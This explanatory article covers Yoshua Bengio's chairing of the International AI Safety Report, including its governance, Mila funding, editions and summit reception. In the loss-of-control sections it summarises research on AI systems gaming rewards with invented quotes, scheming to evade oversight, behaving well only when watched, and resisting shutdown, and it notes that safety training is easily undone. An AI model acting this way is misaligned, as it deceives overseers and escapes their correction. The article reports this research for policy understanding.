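# Yoshua Bengio's reflections on chairing the International AI Safety Report

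## How the report is made and where Bengio has written about it

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of the scientific evidence on what advanced AI systems can do, what risks they carry and how to manage those risks. Yoshua Bengio, who has chaired every edition, is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a joint winner of the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing. He founded Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and in June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that researches AI safety.

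Thirty countries agreed at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 to develop an independent international report on the most advanced AI. The United Kingdom, as host, commissioned Bengio to deliver it, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the web page for the first full edition.

The International AI Safety Report covers only general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many kinds of task, such as the models behind chatbots. The risks it covers include loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The report is written for policymakers, who face what Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the "evidence dilemma" in the second full edition. A government that acts before the evidence is firm may lock in measures that do not work, but if it waits for conclusive data, the harm may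 happen first.

### The comparison with the climate panel

People usually compare the report with the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio's blog post of 19 June 2024, named the IPCC as the inspiration. *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, a UK government press release of January 2025, repeated the point. The two processes are partly alike, in that scientists review existing research instead of running new studies, governments nominate some of the experts, and the authors do not tell governments which policy to choose.

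The AI report differs from the IPCC's reports in how it is approved. Government delegations approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, so a delegation that objects to a sentence can press for a softer one. For the AI report, the chair has the final decision on content, "including wording in the final version", under the principles and procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The governments' nominees comment on drafts but have no vote.

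This makes the AI report faster to produce and harder for a government to water down, but it also weakens the report's political standing. Governments approve IPCC summaries sentence by sentence, so they cannot easily disown them later. Sending a nominee to comment on the AI report doesn't commit a government to what it says. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, considered this trade-off when the UN was planning its own scientific process. It argued that some coordination would let the UN draw on the report's technical depth and would help with political legitimacy, but warned that too much coordination could slow or compromise the report and make the UN process less inclusive.

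The report also has no permanent international host, unlike the IPCC, which belongs to the UN system. The report relies on staff from one country, the UK, whose government has agreed to supply them until the participating countries settle on a long-term host.

### Who does what

As chair, Bengio starts work on each edition by setting its scope and appointing the writers and senior advisers, and he is ultimately responsible for the text. For the second full report, he and his team narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, which left out topics such as bias and copyright.

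The writers then draft the chapters. The first full report had 28 writers, most of them from universities and research institutes, who worked with a lead writer, Daniel Privitera, and a scientific lead, Sören Mindermann. Because the field moves quickly, the UK government's rules allow the writers to cite high-quality sources that have not been peer reviewed. The writers must also state where experts agree, and where and why they disagree.

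Bengio and colleagues describe two rounds of review. First, outside specialists read early drafts of the parts in their field. The team then sends a consolidated draft to the senior advisers, the Expert Advisory Panel, companies and civil society groups.

The chair picks established researchers as senior advisers to provide direction and advice, and they do not all agree. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and has warned that AI could endanger humanity, has served alongside Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is sceptical of many such warnings.

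Each participating country nominates one member of the Expert Advisory Panel, as do the EU, the UN and, since the first full report, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies. The panel meets at least twice per edition, with Bengio presiding, and includes serving officials as well as researchers. In January 2025 China's member was Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Japan's was Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, and the United States' was Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce. In the second full report, Bengio and colleagues state that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and endorses no policy or regulatory approach. Their list of nominating countries has 29 names instead of 30 and omits the United States. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership page commits members to promoting the findings in their own countries after publication.

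The Secretariat, which organises all this, consists of staff at Mila and at the UK government's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025). They recruit writers, convene the panel, collate its comments and coordinate the edits. They also advise Bengio on whom to appoint and how to make the text suit policymakers, but he makes the decisions.

When panel members disagree about the content, Bengio and the Secretariat first try to bring them to a consensus. If that fails, Bengio decides. The panel then sees a near-final version, and any member who still objects may have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix.

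### Full discretion and no recommendations

Two rules shape what Bengio says about the report. The first is that the experts have full discretion over its content. In his foreword to the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) wrote that it was important to him that the UK government had agreed to "complete independence" for the scientists writing it.

The report is independent in the sense that outsiders can suggest changes, but the writers and the chair decide which to accept. The UK government went too far in stating that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all reviewed drafts of the first full report, and OpenAI joined them for the second. Government nominees commented on both. In his foreword, Bengio thanked the industry and civil society reviewers for making the report more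 comprehensive.

The second rule is that the report makes no policy recommendations. This rule dates from the principles of February 2024, and Bengio noted in his blog post that the writers had left recommendations out "as requested". The writers can therefore describe the evidence dilemma but cannot tell a government how to resolve it.

In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, which he posted on his blog in September 2026, Bengio called for licences for the most advanced AI and compulsory liability insurance. He also wanted developers to prove to outside experts that a system is safe before training it and again before releasing it. He could not have put any of this into the report as advice. A disclaimer in the January 2025 edition states that the text does not represent the views of the chair, and a year later the wording had become "does not necessarily represent".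 Although Bengio is responsible for the report, readers who want his own opinions have to look at what he has published alongside it.

### The editions and Bengio's texts about them

The report has had three main editions: an interim report, followed by two full reports. Between the full reports, the team issued two Key Updates, which are short reports on recent developments.

| Edition | Published | Summit | Contributors | Where Bengio commented |
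|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | 17 May 2024 | Seoul, May 2024 | over 70 | blog post of 19 June 2024 |
| First full report | 29 January 2025 | Paris, February 2025 | 96 | foreword, chair's note, press statement |
| Key Updates | 15 October and 25 November 2025 | none | 69 authors (November) | texts outside the blog |
| Second full report | 3 February 2026 | New Delhi, February 2026 | over 100 | foreword and other texts outside the blog |

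The figures do not all cover the same groups of contributors. Bengio (2025) listed 68 co-authors for the second Key Update in *International AI Safety Report 2025*. The totals for the other editions include advisers and panel members as well as writers. One of these totals is the "over 100 international experts" in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026).

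Bengio counted 96 experts in his foreword to the January 2025 report, while the UK government gave the number as 100 in its press release the same day. The list of contributors matches Bengio's count, with one chair, 33 panel members, a scientific lead, a lead writer, 28 writers and 32 senior advisers. Adding the ten members of the Secretariat would give 106, not 100, so the government probably rounded up. Its web page also describes the report as "written by 100 AI experts", although about 30 people wrote it and the rest advised.

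Bengio's blog has one post about the report, published in June 2024 on the interim edition. RSS Parrot, an automated service that relays new posts from websites, recorded nine other posts on the blog between June 2023 and June 2025, none of them about the report. The last of these, Bengio's *Introducing LawZero*, was still the newest post in July 2026. Bengio returned to the blog that September to write about other subjects, explaining the misbehaviour of AI agents in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* and then publishing his Security Council speech. His website lists the second full report, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), among his publications, with an abstract but no commentary.

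His thoughts on everything after the interim report therefore come from forewords, press statements, interviews and an opinion piece. He can speak more freely in the interviews and the opinion piece. In a foreword he speaks as chair, in a document that is not allowed to recommend policy, and a government press office issued the January 2025 press statement.

### The Mila contract and Bengio's other roles

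The rule of full discretion protects the text from government editing, but the government still pays for much of the work through Mila, Bengio's own institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced in *International Resource* (2025), a procurement notice of 23 April, that it would award Mila a £720,000 contract for the second full report without competition. The money was for hiring and paying the specialists who would write the report, along with designers, copyeditors and proofreaders. In a later notice, also titled *International Resource* (2025), the department recorded its decision of 19 May to make the award, for work from June 2025 to the end of March 2026.

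Mila had already held a smaller contract for the report, worth £200,000 and dated 16 August 2024. DESNZ and DSIT Group Commercial, the purchasing office that two UK departments share, recorded it in a notice titled *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Officials had also awarded that contract without competition, saying that only Mila could supply the services.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave two main reasons in 2025 for contracting through Mila, Bengio's institute. Ministers had appointed Bengio directly, and the department considered it essential that the writers be accountable to him, which a contract through Mila would ensure. It also cited Mila's expertise and its concentration of deep learning researchers. The first reason fits the report's rules, since writers who answer to the chair are better placed to resist officials. But the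 arrangement also means that Bengio selects the writers, his institute employs them, and a government with a stake in the subject funds the institute. The department stated in the notice that it had prepared a conflicts assessment.

In November 2026, Peter Kahl, a critic who writes about governance, discussed that assessment and Bengio's other positions in *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026). He asked who checks how one expert's roles interact when a different institution has approved each one. Bengio's roles include co-chairing the UN Scientific Panel, the 40-member body on AI that the General Assembly created in August 2025. Kahl's main example involves the AI Security Institute, which hosts the report's Secretariat and also runs the Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping AI systems under control. The UK government named Bengio to the project's expert advisory board, and LawZero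 later won a grant from the project.

Kahl reports the government's answers to questions from members of the House of Lords on both matters. Asked whether it would publish the conflicts assessment for the Mila contract, or a summary, the government replied that the law requires only confirmation that an assessment took place, which it had given. It did not say whether it would publish a summary. Asked about the Alignment Project in October 2026, the government said that LawZero's grant was worth up to £697,756 over 21 months, for staff costs and overheads, and that the advisory board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions". It did not say which interests board members had declared or whether any had stepped aside, though it had been asked both.

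The AI Security Institute's published account of the selection supports the claim of separation. The institute received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101, and had expert reviewers and a moderation board assess the full proposals before it funded 60. This makes it unlikely that Bengio's seat on the advisory board decided LawZero's award. It does not settle Kahl's point that an advisory board can influence a programme's priorities before anyone applies. The first call for proposals came out on the day the government announced the board, and the government has not said whether officials consulted the board's members about the call beforehand.

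Kahl says he is raising "questions for the institution, not allegations against the scientist," and notes that the government disclosed the LawZero project and Bengio's connection to it. He asks only that an institution giving an expert a role consider the expert's other roles where they are relevant, and not assume that someone else has already done so.

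## The interim report of May 2024 and the blog post about it

The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, Privitera, Besiroglu et al., 2024), came out on 17 May, four days before the Seoul summit opened. Bengio published a short blog post about it on 19 June. The post has a paragraph on how the report came about, five takeaways and an invitation to newcomers to read the full report. Most of the post matches the report, but it is much less specific about how strong the evidence was.

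### The post checked against the report

Bengio put the number of contributors at "over 70", including 32 panel members and 26 senior advisers. The list at the front of the report has the same two figures. Adding the 16 writers and the scientific coordinator, Sören Mindermann, gives the report's total of 75, which doesn't include Bengio. His "40 pages of citations" is also about right, since the references start on page 91 and run to 861 entries. An asterisk marks references from AI companies or mainly from their staff.

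He was less accurate about the report's subject. He wrote that it studies the impact AI could have if governments and society "fail to deepen their collaboration on AI safety". Almost the same sentence appears in the UK government's press release of 17 May, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* (2024). The report reviews what AI can do, its risks and the technical safeguards, rather than the effects of failing to collaborate, and it leaves out how regulation might affect the speed of development.

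The post groups risks into the same three classes as the report. Malicious use covers scams, deepfakes, disinformation, cyberattacks and biological weapons. Malfunctions include unsafe products, bias and loss of control. The systemic risks are market concentration, the "AI divide" between countries that develop AI and those that don't, and risks to jobs, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio only lists the risks, whereas the report also assesses how good the evidence is for each.

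| Risk | The writers' judgement in May 2024 |
|---|---|
| Scams and fake content | relatively well documented |
| Bias | well evidenced and unsolved |
| Cyberattacks | no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated tasks |
| Biological weapons | no strong evidence of a risk from current systems; future threats hard to rule out |
| Loss of control | broad consensus that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities |
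| Job losses | many economists expected new jobs to offset them, possibly completely |

Someone who read only the post could therefore think that the evidence on biological weapons was as good as the evidence on scams.

Bengio wrote that the trends in AI progress could level off at any moment, or could speed up if AI became a tool for AI research. According to the interim report, developers had each year been training leading models with about 4 times as much computing power and 2.5 times as much data as the year before, while better algorithms made the same computing power go 1.5 to 3 times as far. If this continued, some models would by the end of 2026 use 40 to 100 times the computing power of the largest models published in 2023. The report covers the idea that AI might speed up AI research in only a short paragraph, which says that language models already helped with programming and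 with selecting training data, and that the effect on progress would become harder to predict as the models improved.

Bengio wrote that technical safeguards "all have limitations", and called tests for dangerous capabilities "an important first line of defense". The interim report was less positive about the tests, describing them as spot checks that often miss hazards because a system may behave differently with other users or after small modifications. It also found that attackers could usually get round a model's safeguards with low to moderate effort, even when developers had trained the model on examples of attacks. Since no single method could guarantee safety, the report suggested layering several, so that if one failed another might still work.

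The post also mentions approaches that offer different levels of assurance, a subject Bengio himself researches. The report cites *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) several times. Bengio wrote that paper with David Dalrymple, one of the senior advisers, and others. It proposes building AI systems that come with mathematical guarantees of safety. According to the report, useful guarantees of this kind were not yet possible for general-purpose AI.

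Bengio's last takeaway is the most forceful. He wrote that the decisions of societies and policymakers will shape AI, and he urged people to use "our collective agency" without delay because of the size of the potential effects and the uncertain timeline to human-level AI, which the report carefully distinguishes from general-purpose AI. The executive summary has a milder version, in which nothing about the future of AI is inevitable and much depends on what societies and governments choose. Some of the urgency was already in the report's conclusion, where Bengio, Privitera and colleagues invoked the precautionary principle and saw "an urgent need" for consensus and for resources to study and reduce the risks. That comes close to a recommendation, though the report otherwise leaves policymakers to decide how cautious to be.

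The post doesn't cover the report's shortcomings, which Bengio had described frankly in his chair's note at the end of the report. He wrote that the short time available had left "many important issues unaddressed or only covered briefly". He had kept companies out of the process to avoid conflicts of interest and had heard from very few civil society groups. He invited both to send evidence. He also wanted the next edition to be more explicit about how convincing individual studies were, and to give more space to the environment and the AI divide.

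### What the experts disagreed about

In the post, Bengio praised the report for making clear where scientists disagree, but he didn't give either side's reasons, which the report covers over several pages.

The broadest disagreement was about scaling, which means training models with more computing power and data. Some researchers expected that scaling, with perhaps a few moderate new ideas, could produce systems that match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks. Their main evidence was that as language models grow, they get better at predicting the next word by a predictable amount, and their scores on broad tests rise too. GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, scored 42.5% on MATH, a test of mathematical problem-solving on which earlier systems had done badly. Later work raised the score to 84.3%, close to that of human experts, by using the same model in better ways. This second gain is therefore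 evidence for refining existing methods more than for scaling.

Sceptics argued that deep learning, the technique behind all these systems, lacks parts of intelligence that scaling alone will not supply: causal reasoning, common sense, the ability to form abstractions from limited data, and a flexible model of how the world works. If they are right, further progress depends on conceptual breakthroughs, which are rare and unpredictable and could take many years. The interim report added that the scaling laws only describe past results and are not mathematically guaranteed to hold for larger models.

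Even if scaling works, developers might run out of data, chips or electricity. The largest technology companies had enough cash for training runs 100 to 1,000 times bigger than the latest ones, but good text on the internet was limited, and a new chip factory takes three to five years to build. There were partial remedies, such as training a model on the same text four times, which could bring roughly the same benefit as four times as much text. One computing provider had recently bought a data centre with a 960-megawatt power supply, enough for a training run about 100 times the size of GPT-4's, but at the current rate of growth developers would need more than that within a few years.

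The experts also disagreed about whether past gains included progress on basics such as causal reasoning. On the optimistic side, models had improved at common-sense problems in unusual settings. Anthropic's Claude 3 came close to graduate-level experts on a science test written after the model's initial training, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers. Sceptics could point to other cases in which developers had accidentally trained models on the answers to a test. A model may also give the right answer without identifying the underlying cause. Some failures were very unlike human ones. For example, a model trained on the sentence "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany" could not necessarily say who the ninth chancellor was.

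The interim report found general agreement that AI in 2024 fell short of human reasoning. It also suggested that both camps could be right, since models reasoned less well than most people but improved with each generation.

Most experts agreed that the AI systems of May 2024 were too limited to pose a significant risk of loss of control, but they disagreed about future systems. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it improbable but severe enough to deserve attention.

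The case for concern begins with training, in which developers reward something measurable that stands in for what they really want. A system can learn to score well in ways they did not intend. Chatbots, for example, learn to agree with users because users rate agreement highly. More capable systems can find more of these shortcuts. In mathematical models of idealised AI agents that pursue a goal, many agents with enough planning ability would gather resources, interfere with oversight and avoid shutdown, because doing so helps them reach the goal. In a few case studies, AI systems had learned to mislead others without being prompted to. Commercial pressure could make this worse by pushing companies to hand decisions over to AI.

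On the other side, most of the mathematics assumes that an agent's goal is chosen at random, whereas developers have considerable influence over their systems' goals. Some of the more capable recent models had been easier to control, thanks to better tools for training and oversight. Some researchers also saw little progress towards the kind of AI that others feared. Even an AI system that nobody can withdraw would not necessarily cause a catastrophe, just as computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

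The writers couldn't settle how likely loss of control was because there was no agreed method for estimating it, though later editions had more evidence to draw on. They cited a statement in which several hundred AI researchers called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but noted that the statement does not explicitly mention loss of control and that scientists' opinions cannot replace research.

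### Ireland's objection

Only one of the 32 panel members had an objection noted in the report. Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, the Irish nominee, found the general tone "excessively negative". He accepted that the writers had described the future of AI as open, but feared the language might suggest that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which would lead policymakers to take less notice of the report.

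In a second note, Seoighe asked that future editions assess how generative AI affects education, democracy and the information people receive, and that they cover regulation that could reduce the harm. He also wanted them to cover human rights assessments, and called their absence a "significant omission". The report contains no reply to either note.

The tone is negative partly because the writers' assignment was to identify risks, and they did not try to assess the benefits in full. Bengio wrote in his chair's note that balance had been "especially important" to him, and in the press release two other panel members, Nuria Oliver of Spain and Ziv Katzir of Israel, praised the report as balanced. Seoighe's request about regulation was outside the report's scope, which excluded political and legal measures, although the writers called them "equally important". Bengio did not mention the objection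 in his June post.

### Bengio's own case in July 2024

About three weeks after that post, Bengio set out his own position in a blog post of 9 July, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (Bengio, 2024). He answered thirteen kinds of sceptic, from people who think human-level AI is impossible to people who think treaties won't work.

Bengio's main argument is that anyone who says there is nothing to worry about needs very strong evidence, because the worst outcome is human extinction. Companies are racing to build AI that equals or surpasses humans, he argued, and nobody knows how to make sure such a system would behave as its developers intend. He found that most of the arguments for not worrying fell far short.

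Some critics compare this to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss justifies acting on even a tiny probability. Bengio replied that the probability was not tiny. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance of AI causing extinction-level harm at 5%. He conceded that such numbers rest on intuition and are not enough on their own to drive policy.

Bengio repeatedly referred readers to the interim report for evidence, but he went further than it did on at least two points. One was whether advanced AI would resist human control. According to the report, the evidence for this under realistic conditions was weak, and it was unclear how well the mathematical findings applied to real systems. In July, Bengio wrote that research gave clues against the hope that advanced AI would be kind to us, and that researchers had already detected signs of dangerous tendencies.

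Bengio explained how such behaviour could arise. Suppose that people give an AI system a goal and a safety rule written in ordinary language. If the system can easily reach the goal under every reading of the rule, there is no problem. If it can't, it will tend to look for a reading that fits the letter of the rule but not its spirit, as corporate lawyers do with legislation. This is plausible, and the interim report had described similar behaviour. But the report had also said that some newer systems were easier to control. Bengio left this out, though he acknowledged that experts disagree about loss of control.

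The other point was speed. Bengio argued that an AI system as good as the best human AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies at once, which might take the field from human-level to superhuman AI "in a matter of months". The interim report gave no such estimate. Bengio acknowledged that progress could also stall for decades, so he was describing a possibility, but it was much more important to his argument than to the report's.

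In July he was also free to recommend policies, which the report could not do under its rules. He was willing to slow down and "find the cure for cancer a bit later" if that made AI safer. He suggested that governments could force AI companies to give civil society and independent scientists seats on their boards, and could use controls on advanced chips to check that countries were keeping to a treaty. He described investment in safety, regulation and treaties as "the consensus" of the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

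### The reception in London and Seoul

In the UK government's press release of 17 May, Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, said that the work of Bengio and his team would "play a substantial role informing our discussions" in Seoul. Bengio said in the same release that AI could do great good if people used, developed and regulated it responsibly.

Thirteen other experts commented, and most praised the report. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University called it "timely and authoritative". Yi Zeng, China's panel member, welcomed it as a starting point but doubted that anyone could prevent all the risks it describes. All thirteen had worked on the report as writers, advisers or panel members, so their comments are poor evidence of what outsiders thought.

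At the summit, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May, and ministers agreed a separate statement the next day, as the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records. In an annex to the declaration, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the leaders said they intended to use "assessments such as the International AI Safety Report" to guide and align their policies, "where appropriate".

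The annex contains no specific commitments, such as a deadline, funding or a duty to respond to the report's findings. It also doesn't mention regulation or treaties, so it doesn't support Bengio's claim of a consensus. The ten countries were only a third of those that had nominated panel members, and did not include China.

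## The first full report of January 2025 and the Paris summit

The first full report came out on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the AI Action Summit opened in Paris. In his foreword, Bengio described it as an "unprecedented effort" by 96 experts to reach a shared scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI and how to manage them.

He named two changes in AI since the interim report. New models did markedly better at tests of programming and scientific reasoning, and many companies were investing in AI agents, which plan and act towards a goal with little or no human oversight. The writers had also tried to make every section of the report more rigorous, added a discussion of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), and put more emphasis on gaps in the evidence and on the difficulties policymakers face.

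Bengio wrote that governments need to know the current science to keep up with a fast-moving field, and that he hoped the report would help them ensure that people everywhere could enjoy the benefits of AI safely. Clara Chappaz and Peter Kyle, the ministers responsible for AI in France and the UK, were more emphatic in a joint foreword: "There will be no adoption of this technology without safety".

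### The note on o3

The main text of the report uses only evidence published before 5 December 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced the first test results of o3, a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem step by step before it answers). Bengio discussed the results in a chair's note at the front.

The note charts scores on four tests, covering competition mathematics, advanced mathematics, software engineering and abstract reasoning. Bengio wrote that on some tests o3 did better than many human experts, though not all. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the model solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems by more than 60 mathematicians. OpenAI had helped pay for the test, but its funding became public only when the company announced o3's score.

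The abstract reasoning score surprised Bengio, who wrote that many experts, "including myself", had until recently thought it out of reach. The test, ARC-AGI, is run by ARC Prize and consists of puzzles meant to measure how well a system solves problems unlike any it has seen. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that o3 scored 75.7% within the usual cost limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power.

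The o3 results suggested that developers could overcome some earlier limitations by letting a finished model use more computing power on each problem, in addition to scaling up training. Researchers call this inference scaling. Bengio's main conclusion was that progress might therefore stay fast or even accelerate. But inference scaling is expensive. ARC Prize later estimated that o3 cost $26 per puzzle in its cheaper setting and $4,560 in the other, while a person would solve one for about $5. Bengio cited R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, as a sign that researchers were bringing such costs down.

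The results were also relevant to a disagreement among the experts about whether language models can reason. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin suggested in its summary of the report, *Final report of the IPCC of AI*, that o3 might shift opinion.

Bengio was more careful about what o3 meant for safety. Earlier gains in AI's scientific and programming abilities had produced more evidence of biological and cyber risks, so he asked readers to remember that AI had advanced since the report assessed those risks. But nobody yet had evidence of o3's real-world effects, or enough information to confirm or rule out major new dangers. He called gathering that evidence an urgent priority for the coming weeks and months.

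His caution was justified. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version from the one ARC Prize had tested. Epoch AI, the institute behind FrontierMath, found that the released model solved about 10% of FrontierMath's problems, according to Gülen's *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (2025). The December score was therefore a poor guide to the product people could use, though this does not prove the score false.

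### What the report found

In 2019 the best language model could not reliably write a coherent paragraph or always count to ten. By late 2024 leading models could hold long conversations, write short programs and match experts on some science tests. If trends continued, by 2030 developers would be training some models with 10,000 times the computing power of the largest 2023 models. The International AI Safety Report did not use this figure to forecast what AI would be able to do, and said progress over the following months and years could be anything from slow to extremely rapid.

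Some harms were already well established, including scams, sexual images made without the subject's consent, biased answers and breaches of privacy. Evidence of other risks, including biological weapons, had grown since the interim report. In new experiments, an AI system sometimes wrote better plans for producing such weapons than human experts with internet access. One AI company had raised its biological risk rating for its best model from "low" to "medium". An attacker would still need considerable expertise and resources to carry out such a plan. The report could not fully assess the risk because much of the relevant research is classified.

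Researchers had also built AI systems that could find and exploit some security flaws on their own. With human help, AI had found a previously unknown flaw in widely used software.

The International AI Safety Report cited an estimate that AI could affect, for better or worse, 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. Customer service agents who used AI became 14% more productive on average, while writers' monthly earnings on one online job market fell by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. Some economists thought widespread automation and falling wages were possible within ten years, but others did not expect such changes soon.

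Every method of reducing the risks had serious limitations. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but researchers could undo the safeguards of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, by training it on ten harmful examples. Users got around the safety training of o1, the model before o3, within days of its release. Layering safeguards, as the interim report had suggested, can add cost and delay. Developers also understood little of how their models work inside, so they found faults hard to predict or explain.

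### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report illustrated the evidence dilemma with students' use of AI to cheat, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. Suppose an education ministry had considered redesigning its exams at the start of that year. It would have had almost no evidence of a problem, and might have spent money on the redesign for nothing. If it had waited a year, it would have had plenty of evidence, but cheating would already have been widespread.

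A school system can recover from a year like that, but people might not be able to recover from a loss of control over AI. Preparing for it would take a lot of work on technical safety and on governments' ability to test AI. If AI advanced extremely fast and its faults were hard to detect, governments that waited for clear evidence might not have time to do that work. If governments prepared early and the risk never materialised, the work would have been unnecessary.

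The report describes two arrangements that could ease the dilemma. A company or government can decide in advance which test results will trigger which safeguards, then put each safeguard in place only when the evidence arrives. Alternatively, a regulator can require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it, so that a lack of evidence delays the release rather than the safeguard. Both arrangements need good tests, but existing tests often missed hazards and could overestimate or underestimate a model's capabilities.

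### Loss of control and open-weight models

As in the interim report, the experts agreed that existing AI could not undermine human control but disagreed about future systems. Some thought that loss of control and other large-scale dangers were decades away, while others thought AI could harm whole societies within a few years.

Much of the disagreement about timing is about how fast AI will improve. The report listed ten abilities that might, in some combination, let an AI system undermine human control, including deception, persuasion, hacking and the ability to copy itself. It said that AI acquiring enough of these within several years could not be ruled out if progress was extremely rapid, but called this unlikely if progress was slower. Rudimentary versions of some had already appeared. A research organisation that tested o1 for OpenAI reported that the model had the basic capabilities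 for simple "scheming", or achieving a goal by evading human oversight.

An AI system with these abilities would not necessarily use them against people. Someone might instruct it to, but researchers worry more about training that goes wrong. In one study, people with limited time rated an AI system's summaries of texts. The system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but less accurate, some with invented quotations that the raters took for real. In another, researchers rewarded an AI system for picking up a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place during training, so the system learned to go there, and it ignored the coin when the researchers moved it.

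The experts disagreed about whether such faults will become more serious. People will find it harder to judge an AI system's work as tasks become more complex, and a system that can tell when people are watching might behave well only then. The report compared this to a dog that stays off the sofa only while its owner is at home. On the other hand, human feedback had made models much less likely to produce offensive text, AI can help people give better feedback, and systems trained on a wider range of examples usually make fewer mistakes like the one with the coin. The report called the evidence mixed. Researchers had studied hidden misbehaviour mainly in artificial experiments, which give little indication of how common it would be in practice.

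The experts broadly agreed on how to assess the danger of open-weight models, but in many areas they lacked the evidence to do it. They looked at marginal risk, which is how much an open release adds to a danger compared with what people can already do using closed models or other technology. The results varied by subject. People with access to a chatbot in 2023 did not get significantly more information about biological weapons than people with only the internet. But the open release of image generators such as Stable Diffusion significantly increased sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented.

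The main argument for openness is that few organisations can afford to build these models. The computing power to train Google's Gemini cost an estimated $191 million, but a small team can download an open model and adapt it to a minority language, for example. Outsiders can also examine an open model more thoroughly for faults. However, malicious users can remove its safeguards. Llama 3.1 405B, a leading open-weight model of 2024, fits on a USB stick, and a developer cannot recall a model once people have copies.

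Marginal risk is also a flawed measure. If each release adds only a little risk, a regulator could approve every one and still end up with an unacceptable total. The International AI Safety Report therefore favored having companies or regulators set a limit on tolerable risk first. It also reached no firm conclusion on whether open releases weaken the largest AI companies. Small firms can build products on a free model, but the company that released it can use their improvements and recruit people who already know its technology.

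### Complaints about length and balance

The report has more than 200 pages before the references. The *AI Action Summit report* from AI for Good, a UN-backed platform, called it long and noted that a former Chinese ambassador to the UK had suggested "TL:DR", internet slang for "too long; didn't read". Fu Ying, who once held that post, also had a "testy exchange" with Bengio in Paris, according to Silicon UK's *International Tensions Surface At Paris AI Summit*. Busy officials could read just the two pages of key findings or the ten-page summary that open the safety report.

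AI for Good also found the report "somewhat out of kilter" with the summit's more pragmatic approach to safety, which favoured "tools not rules". This describes the report's mood better than its content, which includes a long section on technical tools and no proposals for rules. Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025) made a similar mistake in a caption saying the report had "pushed for tighter regulations".

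Mark MacCarthy, who teaches at Georgetown University, objected to the whole idea of existential risk from AI. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025), he welcomed the summit as a chance to marginalise such risks "once and for all". These risks take up little of the report, which has about ten pages on loss of control. The report had also answered the charge of one-sidedness in advance by stating that AI helps people and organisations in most of its uses.

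### The Paris summit

The UK government promoted the report as a "global handbook on AI safety" that would inform the Paris discussions. In the government's press release, Kyle described what AI could do for economic growth and public services, then said that safety "must be baked in from the outset". Chappaz wanted scientific research to remain "the fundamental pillar". Bengio said in the release that AI presents significant risks that governments worldwide must manage carefully. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) included the same statement.

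Bengio presented the report on 6 February at the École normale supérieure, a university in Paris. He said there that proof of further risks, such as biological attacks and cyberattacks, was "steadily appearing", according to *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (The Sun, Malaysia). He presented it again on 11 February, the summit's second day, at a conference that the French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2025) organised with Microsoft and others.

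The report was much less prominent at the summit. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk, wrote in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, that discussion of the report was "relegated to a back room". Knott, a New Zealand computer scientist, wrote in the lecture slides *A summary of what's in the 2025 International AI Safety Report* that the report was meant to inform the Paris talks, but "that didn't happen!"

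Ó hÉigeartaigh had wanted a summit about safety, so he was not neutral, but journalists described the same mood. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) quoted Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that "The biggest risk could be missing out". It also reported that, according to OpenAI executives, government leaders were privately more interested in getting data centres built than in safety.

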